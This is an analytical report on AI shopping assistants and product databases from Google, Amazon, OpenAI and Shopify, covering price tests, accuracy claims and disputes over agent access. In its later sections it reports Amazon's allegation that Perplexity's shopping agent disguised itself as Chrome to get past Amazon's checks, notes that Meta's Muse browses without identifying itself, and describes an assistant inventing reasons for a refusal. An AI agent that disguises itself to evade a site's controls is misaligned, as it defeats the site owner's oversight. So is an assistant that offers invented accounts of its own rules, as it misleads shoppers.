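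Google employees promote the Shopping Graph to companies that build agents. In the September LinkedIn post that Rijo reported, Heiko Hotz argued that "agentic commerce runs on grounding data" and mentioned both ChatGPT and Gemini as places where shoppers find products. The post did not announce a new product or a new way to access the data. In January, Google Cloud had listed the Shopping Graph among the assets it brings to retail customers. Google is also working with Kroger and other retailers on an agent that would bring AI Mode's abilities into a retailer's own app. Some companies may therefore be able to use the data under private agreements, though Google has not published terms for this.

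### How Google earns from shopping answers

Google earns money from shopping results by selling ads. It did not mention a commission on sales in its January and May 2026 announcements of UCP checkout. Google does not appear to publish how much of its revenue comes from shopping results, so outsiders cannot tell how much AI Mode has added to that revenue.

Ads in AI Mode have become more common since Google introduced a shopping ad format for it on 11 February 2026. In March, outside analysts noticed sponsored shops in AI Mode's product panels. Shoppers could easily mistake an ad for an unpaid recommendation, since by late May little more than a small "Sponsored" label distinguished the two, according to PPC Land.

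Another format, Direct Offers, lets a brand show a special deal to someone shopping in AI Mode. Constellation Research's *Google launches agentic commerce tools, Universal Commerce Protocol* lists free shipping and bundles among the possible deals, and Petco, Samsonite and e.l.f. Cosmetics among the companies in the pilot. In May, Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026) announced that people would soon be able to buy directly from these offers and from Shopping ads on YouTube. The checkout can therefore make Google's ads more valuable even if Google takes no cut of the sale.

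It is unclear to advertisers how Google counts a sale that starts with an ad click and ends on Google's own page, and Rijo found no documentation of this. Shops may also lose the visit to their website, where they would normally learn about the customer.

### Independent tests

No independent test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have checked whether the prices and product facts in Google's AI shopping answers are correct. The available tests mostly measure which products and sellers appear. The largest come from Productrise, which sells tracking of products in Google's results and so has an interest in showing that retailers need it.

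In July 2026, Productrise ran more than 100,000 identical searches in standard search and AI Mode over 21 days, in the US and the UK. Standard search returned at least one product for about 88% of them and AI Mode for about 23%. When products appeared, standard search showed 22.5 on average and AI Mode showed 4.3. Multiplying these figures gives an average of about 20 products per search in standard search and one in AI Mode, which is why Productrise's headline says AI Mode shows 95% fewer products. For "neck cream", AI Mode gave only text with links to reviews, while standard search showed a row of products to buy.

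The researchers typed short keywords because they believe most people reach AI Mode from the ordinary search box. A detailed request, such as the one about a bag for Portland, might bring up more products. Productrise's founder, Hugo Huijer, also suggests that AI Mode can show less at first because users are expected to ask follow-up questions.

In a second test, from 9 to 31 August, Productrise compared AI Mode with the "Popular products" carousel in standard search, matching products by Google's own identifier for the same query on the same day. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Prices Differ From Product Carousel For Same Items* reports that only 1.28% of the carousel's products also appeared in AI Mode. This figure exaggerates the difference between the two because AI Mode lists far fewer products. When both returned products, the carousel had an average of 27.8 and AI Mode 3.9,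 so the overlap would have been only about 14% even if every AI Mode product had also been in the carousel. An average of 0.94 products appeared in both, about a quarter of AI Mode's list.

The most widely reported result concerned prices. Rijo (2026), in *AI Mode shows the same products 21.6% more expensive, Productrise finds*, explains that the test compared the first offer displayed for each matched product, not the cheapest one available. The published percentages imply this breakdown:

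| First price in AI Mode, compared with the carousel | Share of matched products |
|---|---|
| The same | 61.9% |
| Higher | 26.1% |
| Lower | 12.0% |

Most matched products therefore had the same price in both places. Extreme cases, such as a used item in the carousel matched with a new one in AI Mode, raised the 21.6% average considerably. When AI Mode's price was higher, the median difference was 22.2% but the average was 88.5%. When it was lower, the median difference was 7.8%. If every difference had equalled the median for its group, AI Mode would have been only about 5% more expensive on average.

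The first seller listed differed for 49.6% of the matched products. For example, AI Mode might list shop A's $24 offer for the F20 filter first, while the carousel lists shop C's $15 offer first. Google told the news site Futurism that it had not verified the findings, but that both kinds of result use the Shopping Graph and that shoppers can click on a product to compare sellers. If both do use it, the differences probably come from how Google selects and orders offers, and a shop with a complete and accurate record could still be missing from the answer.

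Productrise did not compare Google's prices with those on the shops' own websites, so its test provides no evidence that shoppers paid more than the shops were asking. Google prohibits merchants from charging more through its checkout than on their own sites, though some may not comply. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reports that Google pointed to this rule in January 2026 after Lindsay Owens, a critic of the new checkout, warned of overcharging.

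In 2025, Amplifying asked AI Mode and ChatGPT 132 shopping questions three times each and found that the two agreed on the best product only 47% of the time. The disagreement does not show which system, if either, was wrong, and both have changed a lot since.

ProMarket describes a laboratory experiment in which 265 people had €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep what they did not spend. Some used ordinary online search, while others used Gemini, ChatGPT or a version of ChatGPT instructed to promote expensive products. People who used chatbots tended to spend more without getting better goods. Because participants bought from Amazon, the experiment tested the effect of chatbot advice, not the accuracy of the Shopping Graph.

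## How Amazon's assistant answers now and what the plan would change

Amazon already offers its shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, throughout its US store. The World Product Graph would give it more product data to draw on. According to accounts of the internal document, many of the assistant's answers are wrong or incomplete. Amazon says this assessment is badly out of date and that accuracy is now about 97%. Better records would probably prevent some errors and make answers cheaper to produce, but they would not change what Amazon lets the assistant disclose.

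### From Rufus to Alexa for Shopping

Amazon launched the assistant as Rufus in February 2024. On 13 May 2026 it merged Rufus with Alexa+, the general assistant on its Echo devices, and gave the combined assistant its present name. Shoppers had to tap an icon to open Rufus, but the new assistant works from the main search bar by default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). It recognises text such as "Breville Barista Express vs Pro" as a question and can answer with a comparison.

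The assistant draws on Amazon's catalogue, the web and what Amazon knows about the customer, including past purchases and conversations with Alexa at home. In an example from Amazon, a customer types that an E07 error code is flashing on the dishwasher. The customer once asked Alexa about detergent pods for a Bosch machine, so the assistant gives advice for a Bosch.

Amazon reports that Rufus helped more than 300 million customers in 2025. The United States has only about 340 million people, including children, so the figure almost certainly includes shoppers in other countries where Rufus was available. Alexa for Shopping launched only for US customers, who can use it for free without a Prime membership. Amazon nevertheless credits the 300 million to Alexa for Shopping in its marketing for a version of the technology that it sells to other retailers. The figure is therefore a poor estimate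 of how many people use the assistant today.

Amazon also credits Rufus with nearly $12 billion in additional annualised sales in 2025, according to PPC Land. If that is right, the assistant has a large effect on what people buy, but the figure doesn't measure accuracy, because a wrong answer can also lead to a sale.

### What the assistant can buy

A customer can tell the assistant to buy a particular pair of headphones when they are 30% off. The assistant then checks the price regularly and completes the order with the customer's default payment method, according to Amazon's feature guide, updated on 29 October 2026. Google's price tracking prompts the shopper to confirm once the price has dropped.

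Amazon is more careful when the software picks the product. With Scheduled Actions, a customer can ask for healthy children's snacks every month. The assistant researches the snacks and adds them to the cart, but the customer still has to review the cart and check out. This review limits the damage from a bad choice as long as the customer can recognise one.

Buy for Me lets Amazon's customers buy from other companies' shops. According to Amazon's description when it began testing the feature in 2025, the customer taps a button on a product page in Amazon's app and confirms the address, shipping fees, taxes and payment method. Amazon's software then fills in the checkout on the shop's own website with the customer's encrypted details. At the time, the feature ran on Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. The shop receives an order from an email address ending in "buyforme.amazon", according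 to Bloomberg Law, and sends the customer a confirmation.

The shop also handles delivery, returns and customer service. If the assistant recommends the wrong vacuum filter from Amazon's own store, the customer can return it to Amazon. If the filter came from shop C through Buy for Me, the customer has to deal with shop C, which had no part in the advice and may have stricter return rules.

### The document's criticism and Amazon's reply

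According to the document, many of the assistant's answers are factually wrong or incomplete, and customers lack the expertise to notice. This account comes from *Секретный план* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ.

That is plausible, because people usually ask when they do not know the answer. Someone who asks whether the F10 filter fits a V200 vacuum cannot tell that "yes" is wrong until the filter arrives, and perhaps not even then. Complaints and customer ratings will therefore understate the number of errors. Returns would reveal some of them, but not those where the assistant wrongly says that nobody makes a suitable filter, because the customer then has nothing to return.

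According to ПРАЙМ, Amazon responded that the data on the assistant's quality are significantly outdated and that its accuracy is about 97%. Both ПРАЙМ and InternetUA still call the assistant Rufus. If that name comes from the document, the criticism may date from before the merger in May 2026, which would support Amazon's claim that the data are outdated.

The two statements could also both be true. An accuracy of 97% means 30,000 wrong answers per million answers. Amazon said "about", so if it rounded to the nearest percentage point, the true number could be between 25,000 and 35,000. If each of the 300 million customers from 2025 asked one question a year, the assistant would give nine million wrong answers at 97% accuracy, which could fairly be called "many".

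### What the 97% figure leaves open

Overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of questions. Alexa for Shopping can now perform more than 100 everyday tasks, such as checking a gift card balance or tracking a refund. These are easy to get right because Amazon holds the answer in the customer's account. The table shows a hypothetical mix in which these tasks and other simple questions make up nine tenths of the total.

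| Type of question | Answers | Accuracy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders, balances and prices | 900,000 | 99.5% | 4,500 |
| Compatibility and other product research | 100,000 | 74.5% | 25,500 |
| All questions | 1,000,000 | 97% | 30,000 |

In this example the assistant gets a quarter of the harder questions wrong and still reaches 97% overall. Amazon may have tested only product questions, in which case the figure would be much more impressive.

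The result also depends on who judged the answers and how they treated the doubtful ones. Customers would be poor judges if the document is right about their expertise. Experts cannot settle every case either. Hallak and colleagues confirmed only 356 successes and 34 violations of the shopper's requirement among the 3,129 car recommendations they checked. Accuracy would be 98.9% if only confirmed violations counted as errors, 91% if the unconfirmed cases were left out, and 11% if only confirmed successes counted as correct.

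Amazon's figure might also not account for omissions. An answer that gives shop D's price for the F20 but leaves out shop C's cheaper offer contains no false statement. The same may be true when the assistant answers that it has no information.

It is also unclear whether the 97% refers to whole answers or to single facts. A shopping guide that compares five coffee machines contains dozens of facts. If each fact had a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, a guide with only ten facts would have a 74% chance of containing no errors.

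If the assistant answers 97% of product questions correctly and completely, as Amazon said in its reply, better data could raise that figure by at most three percentage points. The main benefit of the World Product Graph would then be to let the assistant answer questions about products Amazon does not currently know about.

### Why better records could allow cheaper models

According to InternetUA, the leaked document also describes the assistant's heavy use of computing as a problem, and the full database is supposed to improve the assistant. The likely reasoning is that a small language model, which needs less computing, can answer well if it is given the facts.

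When the catalogue has no link between a vacuum and its filter, the model has to infer one. It may process several product descriptions, a few dozen reviews and an online manual, then work out which are reliable. Large models are better at this, and processing all that text costs money. If the graph already contains a "fits" link, the software only has to look it up and have the model put it into a sentence.

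If a large model costs 5 cents each time it works out which filter fits the V200, answering 100,000 owners costs $5,000. If a small model can instead look up the answer and phrase it for 0.2 cents, the total falls to about $200, plus 5 cents to create the link once. But Amazon would also have to create links that nobody asks about, and a billion of them at 5 cents each would cost $50 million. Amazon could avoid that expense if brands supplied the links. It could also wait until the first customer asks and store the answer for the next one, which would bring much of the saving without a World Product Graph.

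Published research supports the basic idea. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Asai and colleagues tested language models on about 14,000 factual questions, with and without text retrieved from Wikipedia. Small models with retrieval beat much larger models answering from memory on little-known subjects, though the large models did fine without retrieval on well-known ones. Those models are old now, but memory is still least reliable on obscure subjects such as a replacement filter.

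Two of the experiments on product data found ways to cut costs. Vedula and colleagues at Amazon found that a small model extracted product attributes as accurately as a large one, at about a twelfth of the cost. The small model was given the product's text and a narrow task. When Steiner and colleagues gave shopping agents a prepared index instead of live shop pages, the cost per task fell by four fifths, and the agents found specific products more accurately. Neither experiment tested a complete assistant with as wide a range of questions as Alexa for Shopping gets, so Amazon could save much less.

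### Where retrieved facts are not enough

Retrieval can make an answer worse. Mallen and colleagues found that for about 10% of their questions, a model answered correctly from memory but incorrectly with retrieval, typically because the search returned unhelpful text. A product graph would reduce this risk by storing exact links instead of loosely related passages, but only if the links were correct.

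Opinions are harder to support with data than measurements. If someone asks whether the V200 is quiet enough for a flat with thin walls, the graph can supply its noise level of, say, 72 decibels, but the answer also depends on the walls, the neighbours and the time of day. Every model tested in *CARTBench* sometimes promised, without enough evidence, that a product would suit the user. A cheaper model might well do so more often. If so, Amazon would save money on factual questions but still need a strong model for advice.

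Sources can also disagree about things that no record settles. The F20's maker might say the filter lasts a year with monthly washing, while an independent tester finds that the vacuum loses suction after three washes. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models web pages that supported opposite answers to the same question. The models relied heavily on how closely a page matched the question and largely ignored signs that people look for, such as scientific references or a neutral tone. Newer models may weigh evidence better.

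The World Product Graph could make this problem worse, because much of its data would come from brands. A manufacturer is the best source for a filter's width but a biased one for how well the filter works. If the assistant relied only on the brand's data for both, it would repeat the manufacturer's performance claims to owners and leave out testers' results.

AMALYTIX, a software company that serves Amazon sellers, makes a similar distinction in its account of an experiment with automated shopping research. Amazon's catalogue is well suited to questions about prices, dimensions, ingredients and availability, but safety guidance and independent tests require the web, which was the least reliable source in the experiment. Adding more research also sometimes shifted the answer away from what mattered most to the customer. A larger database could therefore help the assistant with facts about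 a filter but make it more likely to overlook the customer's dust allergy.

### One question with and without the graph

Suppose the owner of the V200 vacuum asks Alexa for Shopping which washable filter under $20 fits it. Amazon sells the V200 and the F10 filter, which is 2 mm too wide for it. Only other shops sell the correct filter, the F20. The table compares how the assistant might proceed with Amazon's current data and with the data the plan describes.

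| Step | Present data | With the World Product Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the vacuum | Past order: V200 | Past order: V200 |
| Find a filter that fits | F10 listing: "for V-series vacuums" | "Fits" link from the maker: F20 |
| Check that it is washable | Yes, from the F10's description | Yes, from the F20's record |
| Check the price | $12 at Amazon | $15 at shop C, $19 at shop D |
| Answer | F10, $12 | F20, $15 at shop C |

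With the present data, the model's answer is reasonable but based on a misleading listing. The F10 appears to meet every condition the owner set and costs $3 less than the F20, but it does not fit properly. The owner may squeeze it in, find that the vacuum has lost suction and blame the vacuum.

A stronger model might avoid the mistake without any new data. It could find a review in which a customer complains that the F10 is too wide for a V200, or find the vacuum's manual online. Shop Direct may already list shop C's F20, since it shows goods from hundreds of thousands of other merchants. The assistant would then have both filters to choose from, but still no record of which one fits.

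With the graph, even a small model could answer correctly, because the maker has already done the difficult step. If the maker had sent no data and blocked Amazon's crawler, the assistant would again have to guess from the F10's listing. If the graph had taken its link from a shop that confused the two filters, the assistant would recommend the F10 more confidently than before.

The graph would not help with the first step, identifying which model the customer owns. If the customer bought the V200 as a gift and has a V100 at home, the F20 is the wrong filter. The dishwasher example has the same problem, since a chat about detergent pods may reveal the machine's brand but not its model. In both cases, asking the customer for the model number would help more than adding records to the graph.

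The last step depends on Amazon's interests as well as its data, because Amazon's own store would lose a filter sale to shop C if the assistant answered correctly. Nothing in the reports suggests that Amazon would hide the F20, but Amazon would not have to show it even with a complete database.

### What the assistant discloses

The most detailed independent study of Alexa for Shopping so far deals with this question of disclosure. *Made in America, Hidden by AI* (Meyer and Harris, 2026) examined how the assistant and Walmart's equivalent, Sparky, handle claims that a product was made in the United States. Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy, where Meyer and Harris work, published the report on 30 July. The centre is hardly neutral towards Amazon, since one of its leaders, Lina Khan, chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency,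 when it sued the company in 2023.

Part of the study tested whether the assistants could spot false labels. The researchers looked for products that had "Made in USA" in the title or listing but whose stated origin was another country or just "imported". Both assistants could generally identify these contradictions when asked.

Adams (2026), writing for the Alliance for American Manufacturing, an advocacy group, reports in *Walmart and Amazon's AI Chatbots Can Spot 'Made in USA' Fraud* that Meyer and Harris found dozens of mislabelled products, together worth thousands of dollars. They wrote that they ran out of time before they ran out of examples, and they conclude that such fraud appears to be common on both sites. But they went looking for such listings, and a few dozen among hundreds of millions of products cannot show what share of "Made in USA" labels are false.

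Another part tested what Alexa for Shopping would show to an ordinary shopper. Baratta (2026) describes the sequence of requests for fly-fishing reels:

1. The researchers asked for a reel made in the USA, and the assistant replied that it had no access to that information.
2. They dropped the condition and received a wide selection, without the American-made reels they wanted.
3. They asked for reels "in USA" instead of "made in the USA", and the assistant listed American-made ones.

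It also readily listed products made in China. The Wall Street Journal Leadership Institute separately reproduced the effect of the wording, according to PPC Land, so the refusal was probably not a random failure. If Amazon had no data on where the reels came from, dropping the word "made" should not have helped. The researchers call the refusal an engineered block, and a filter or trained caution does seem the most likely cause. Neither test shows that every product on the final list was really American.

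The evidence about Amazon's motive is much weaker. Meyer and Harris report that the assistant's own answer attributed the difference to a choice to protect Amazon's overseas sellers. A language model can produce a convincing reason for a rule without information about why the company made it. For example, Sparky's answer to the Columbia researchers attributed retailers' inaction on false labels to a business calculation, but when the Journal's staff asked about one of its own refusals, its answer attributed the refusal to being "overly cautious".

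Legal caution would explain the block at least as well. The FTC allows an unqualified "Made in USA" claim only if all or virtually all of the product was made in the US, and in July 2025 it warned Amazon and Walmart about false claims by sellers on their sites. Amazon may have stopped the assistant from answering questions that contain that phrase to keep it from repeating a seller's false claim.

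In a statement quoted in FOX 29's *Study accuses Amazon, Walmart of deceiving shoppers with false 'Made in USA'*, Amazon rejected the study's conclusion and denied that it intentionally withholds country-of-origin information. The company said that product pages show this information when manufacturers or sellers provide it, and that it is working to make the assistant better at providing it. This supports the researchers on one point, since it means Amazon often has the data the assistant said it lacked.

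The World Product Graph could help prevent some of the false labels. In one case from the study, the assistant's output indicated that an Amazon comparison chart had wrongly labelled a batch of T-shirts as made in the United States. With a record from the manufacturer, Amazon could check which of two conflicting origins was correct before publishing such a chart. The graph would not make the assistant answer a question that Amazon has blocked, but Amazon could lift such a block today without collecting more data.

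## Whether Amazon is entering a race to own product data

Amazon would be joining an existing contest, mainly over whose product data shoppers and their software use. The market research firm eMarketer describes Amazon and Google as racing to define where and how people discover and buy products. That description is easier to defend than Reuters' phrase about owning the world's product information. No company can realistically own most facts about products, because manufacturers want every shop and assistant to have them.

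### What owning product data could mean

In the weakest sense, a company owns product data if it holds a copy. Google holds billions of listings, and Amazon could store records of the same goods without taking anything away from Google. If both have recorded that the F20 filter fits the V200 vacuum, both can tell the vacuum's owner that it fits. They would compete over whose copy is more complete and up to date.

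Owning data can also mean keeping it from others. Amazon can do this with facts that arise inside its own business, such as how many V200 owners returned an F10 filter, but not with the F20's width, which the maker prints on the box.

In the most ambitious sense, owning product data means being the source that others must use. GS1, the organisation that issues GTINs, has something like this position, because a maker that wants a barcode to work in every shop needs a number from GS1. Amazon would have such a position if outside agents made clearly worse choices without its graph. It would also have to let those agents query the graph, so this aim conflicts with keeping others out.

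The claim that Amazon is entering a race to own the data behind AI shopping depends on four premises: that agents need prepared product data, that one company can control that data, that Amazon would build the graph for agents in general and not only for its own assistant, and that Amazon is committed to building the graph. Amazon could want the data for ordinary commercial reasons even if some of these premises are false.

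### Where shoppers begin

The Jerusalem Post's copy of the Reuters story cites a 2025 report by the bank Morgan Stanley on where online shopping starts.

| Situation | Google | Amazon | Walmart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning to research products | 57% | 16% | not given |
| Knowing exactly which product to buy | 23% | 41% | 18% |

Amazon is strong among people who already want a V200 but weak among those still choosing a vacuum cleaner. Whoever answers undecided shoppers' questions can influence what they buy and where. The figures support the document's claim that customers leave Amazon to do research, and they come from a bank rather than from staff seeking approval for a project.

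A single figure for where shopping starts would depend on how often people know what they want. The next table combines Morgan Stanley's percentages for several hypothetical mixes of people who do and don't know. The results are rough because Reuters gives the research figures as shares of shoppers and the other figures as shares of searches.

| Share of shopping trips for a known product | Start on Google | Start on Amazon |
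|---|---|---|
| 30% | 47% | 24% |
| 50% | 40% | 29% |
| 70% | 33% | 34% |
| 90% | 26% | 39% |

The two companies are even when shoppers have already chosen the product on about 70% of trips. Either company could therefore come first in a survey that asks only where people "search for products", depending on which kind of trip the respondents have in mind. Jungle Scout, which sells software to Amazon sellers, reported several times in the early 2020s that more than half of US consumers start product searches on Amazon. Its results could be consistent with Morgan Stanley's, since someone reordering a vacuum filter would probably call that a search but not research.

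Surveys also differ in whom they ask and whether people can give more than one answer. If they can, the shares may add up to well over 100%.

Morgan Stanley's figures predate Alexa for Shopping and Google's Universal Cart, both from 2026, and shoppers' habits may have changed since. GeekWire reports that the consulting firm Accenture estimates more than 30% of online commerce, or about $3.1 trillion, could run through AI agents by 2030. Accenture sells AI services, so it has an interest in a high forecast. But even a third of that would give Amazon a strong reason to care which database the agents use.

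### Whether agents need a prepared database

Steiner and colleagues found that prepared data makes agents faster and cheaper. It might also make their answers more consistent. Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims against evidence, put 220 shopping questions about goods such as laptops, mattresses and sunscreen to free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, five times each. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), 86% of the questions produced a factual conflict that recurred when the researchers repeated the questions.

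One service repeatedly getting a single fact wrong is enough to produce a conflict, even when everything else is correct, so this result does not mean that 86% of answers were wrong. Product.ai also sells a remedy for the problem it measured.

If all four services had used one shared database, many of these conflicts would presumably have disappeared, but an error in a shared record would have reached every service.

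The main argument against the premise is that an agent can look things up itself. To buy a replacement vacuum filter, for example, it can find the part number on the manufacturer's website and search for shops that stock it, without needing a database of everything on sale. The Universal Commerce Protocol makes this easier at the shops that support it. However, the agent still has to find the shops, and many of them block automated visitors.

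Better data would not correct poor judgement either. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes an experiment in which nine AI models made 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. The models bought an obviously fake deal on 37% of the trips, and only Claude Opus never did. Since one model could avoid the deal every time, the others probably had the information they needed but weighed it badly. A database of past prices could still help with some fake discounts, for example by showing that a vacuum "reduced from $600" had never cost more than $250.

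Agents therefore benefit from prepared data but don't strictly need it. The data helps most with questions that involve many shops, such as which one sells the cheapest filter that fits. It helps little when the shopper has already named both the product and the shop.

### Who else has product data

OpenAI is also collecting product data, and began accepting merchants' product feeds for ChatGPT in 2025. That September it introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside the chatbot, and published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a checkout standard developed with the payments company Stripe. By May 2026, according to GeekWire, Instant Checkout had been unsuccessful and OpenAI was working with Shopify and Walmart to show products in ChatGPT. OpenAI needs product data even if people pay elsewhere, because ChatGPT needs a product's price before it can recommend a shop.

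Shopify has the advantage of receiving merchants' prices and stock levels without crawling, because they run their shops on its software. It combines their products in Shopify Catalog, which AI companies can search, and in January 2026 it announced that brands using other software could join. 凤凰网's *亚马逊封禁AI代理Grok Bot 马斯克快速回应：应做个竞品购物网站* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that "Spotify", in contrast to Amazon, announced in September that all its online shops welcome AI agents. "Spotify" is almost certainly a mistake for Shopify, since the music service does not host shops for other companies.

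Walmart launched its assistant, Sparky, in 2025 and has since added it to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Sparky is Walmart's own software, so Walmart may be able to answer shoppers' questions there without giving its whole catalogue to OpenAI or Google. Microsoft has added checkout tools to its Copilot assistant and worked with retailers such as Ralph Lauren. These arrangements change every few months, so some details from May could be out of date by December.

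Retailers also have reasons to hold back. In PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*, the Forrester analyst Sucharita Kodali warns that a retailer selling through ChatGPT may "pay a toll on someone else's highway" for a sale it could have made on its own site. Walmart evidently thinks the extra customers are worth the risk, while Amazon so far mostly does not.

### Whether one company can control the data

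A brand can send the same data to all of these companies. Economists call this use of several competing platforms at once multi-homing, and suppliers do it because each additional platform costs little. For example, the V200's maker can prepare one file with the vacuum's GTIN, weight, voltage and compatible filters, and a distributor such as Salsify can convert it into the format each platform accepts.

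Amazon could offer to pay brands for exclusive rights to their product data, but most would have little reason to agree. Coca-Cola sells through Walmart and many other shops, so it would gain nothing if a chatbot could not tell Walmart's customers what is in a drink. The reports do not suggest that Coca-Cola's agreement with Amazon is exclusive.

One company might still dominate without exclusive contracts. If most shoppers used one database, brands would correct their errors there first, the data would improve, and more shoppers would come. In web search, most people use Google even though website owners let several search engines read their pages. But Google also paid phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default, so its dominance did not come only from its copy of the web. In shopping, too, reaching the customer first may matter more than having the largest database.

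Amazon would also have some control over the data it produces by matching records and inferring links. A competitor could receive the same product feeds, but it would have to repeat that work. This would protect Amazon only while competitors found the work too expensive, and Google has been doing it since at least 2021.

Product data seems more likely to be divided among several companies than owned by one. eMarketer warns that if Amazon keeps its marketplace data to itself and steers people to its own AI tools, retail could split into closed platforms. An agent would then need to check several sources to find the cheapest V200.

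### What would remain exclusive

The data that a brand cannot send to everyone mostly comes from running a shop or a search engine.

| Data about the V200 and its filters | Who has it | Can competitors get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, GTIN, compatible filters | The maker | Yes, from the maker |
| Price and stock at shop C | Shop C | Yes, if shop C allows it |
| Reviews written on Amazon | Amazon | Partly, since many are public |
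| Past purchases and returns on Amazon | Amazon | No |
| Delivery time from Amazon to one address | Amazon | Only by asking Amazon |
| What people searched for and clicked on in Google | Google | No |

Returns may be the most valuable of these for identifying product relationships. Suppose 300 of 1,000 V200 owners who buy the F10 return it, compared with only 40 of every 1,000 V100 owners who buy it. Amazon could conclude that the F10 does not fit the V200, even though it is listed as suitable for all V-series vacuums. Neither Google nor OpenAI could make that comparison unless a large retailer shared its returns data.

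Purchase history helps identify what a customer already owns. Google can learn some of this from its own services, but Amazon has the actual order records. Delivery data can also affect which product a customer buys. A customer whose vacuum has stopped working may prefer a $24 filter that arrives tomorrow to a $15 one that arrives next week.

Amazon already has all this for goods in its own store, without the World Product Graph. The new data in the plan would come from brands and other retailers' websites, which are sources competitors can also approach. The graph's commercial value would therefore come mainly from combining that new data with Amazon's own. For example, Amazon could tell a customer who bought a V200 three years ago that shop C has the right filter, and it would know from its own returns that the cheaper F10 is a bad choice.

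### Amazon's block of Meta's Muse

Amazon's clearest attempts to exclude competitors concern its store. In September 2026 it blocked Muse, Meta's new personal agent, which can browse websites and buy things for its users. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, but Meta declined. Bishop (2026) reported the block on 20 September in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, and listed Amazon's reasons as security, privacy and transparency.

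People who sent Muse to Amazon began to see a pop-up message. It warned that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" broke the Conditions of Use to which Amazon's customers had agreed. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, sets out Amazon's objections in more detail:

- Meta never told Amazon that Muse would use the store.
- Muse does not identify itself while it browses.
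- It appears to capture and store customers' login details.
- It scrapes data from customers' accounts.
- It bypasses the personalisation on Amazon's pages, so customers see products that ignore their shopping history.

Meta had already addressed the concern about login details when it launched Muse, writing that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because secure storage lets it use them without seeing them. Both companies could be describing the same system, since Meta stores the details even if the language model cannot read them. Meta did not answer journalists' questions about the block.

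Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is partly fair, because Muse, like a delivery app, is a business that puts itself between a seller and its customers. But a Muse user already has an Amazon account and pays Amazon's price, so to the user the agent is more like a friend who goes to the shop with a list.

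The argument is also hard to reconcile with Buy for Me, which included merchants who had never agreed to take part. Amazon could reply that it let them opt out and is asking Meta for the same option.

The complaint about personalisation has a commercial side. eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* identifies agents as a threat to Amazon's advertising revenue. Sellers pay for places in Amazon's search results because people look at them, and an agent that goes straight to the F20 bypasses advertisements for other filters. The security concerns may still be valid. Amazon could have both reasons, and would probably prefer to discuss security because customers share that concern.

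TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports in its headline that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Amazon has also asked ChatGPT's bots to stay off its site, but eMarketer notes that the request is not legally binding and that bots can ignore it.

### The reported block of Grok

There is less evidence that Amazon blocked Grok Bot, a personal agent from Elon Musk's company xAI. 凤凰网's *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026), another Chinese article, traces the story to a screenshot that a user posted on the social network X on 15 October. Amazon had shown the user a warning about unauthorised agents, and the bot could then no longer open the site. Sakshi Post's *Musk Hints at Amazon Rival After Grok Shopping Bots Are Blocked* (2026) also attributes the story to a user's claim on X.

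InternetUA's summary of the Reuters story dates the blocks on Muse and Grok to September. That is right for Muse but probably wrong for Grok, unless Amazon blocked it weeks before anyone complained publicly. None of these accounts includes confirmation from Amazon, but the Grok block is still plausible because the warning in the screenshot closely resembles the one Muse users saw.

Musk did not dispute the block. He advised users to have Grok Bot shop elsewhere, where he said prices would be lower, and wrote that perhaps his companies should start an Amazon competitor. He also promised that SpaceX would cover users' losses if the bot bought the wrong thing or leaked their card details. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, had argued that Amazon banning agents was the only opening he could see for its competitors to grow quickly.

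Their argument implies that Amazon can lose sales by keeping agents out. A customer whose agent cannot enter Amazon may abandon the agent, or may let it buy the vacuum filter from shop D. Amazon's low prices and fast delivery make customers more likely to abandon the agent today, but each shop that admits agents makes buying elsewhere a little easier.

The first Chinese report also claims that Amazon has sued over Google's and OpenAI's assistants. This is probably a mistake, because TechSpot describes only plans to block them, and the lawsuit other outlets cover is against Perplexity.

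### The case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet. Its built-in assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account, compare prices and buy products. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, arguing that it had no permission, had ignored requests to stop and had disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser to get past Amazon's checks. In March 2026 a federal district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the assistant from the protected parts of Amazon's site.

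The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States, lifted the order on 4 August. The central reason, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, was that the person using the agent accesses the site, not Perplexity. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its claim under computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The judges also considered the public, writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

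Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that the company called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

On 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. Constantin notes that Amazon now relies on contract law in both disputes, and no longer mainly on hacking law.

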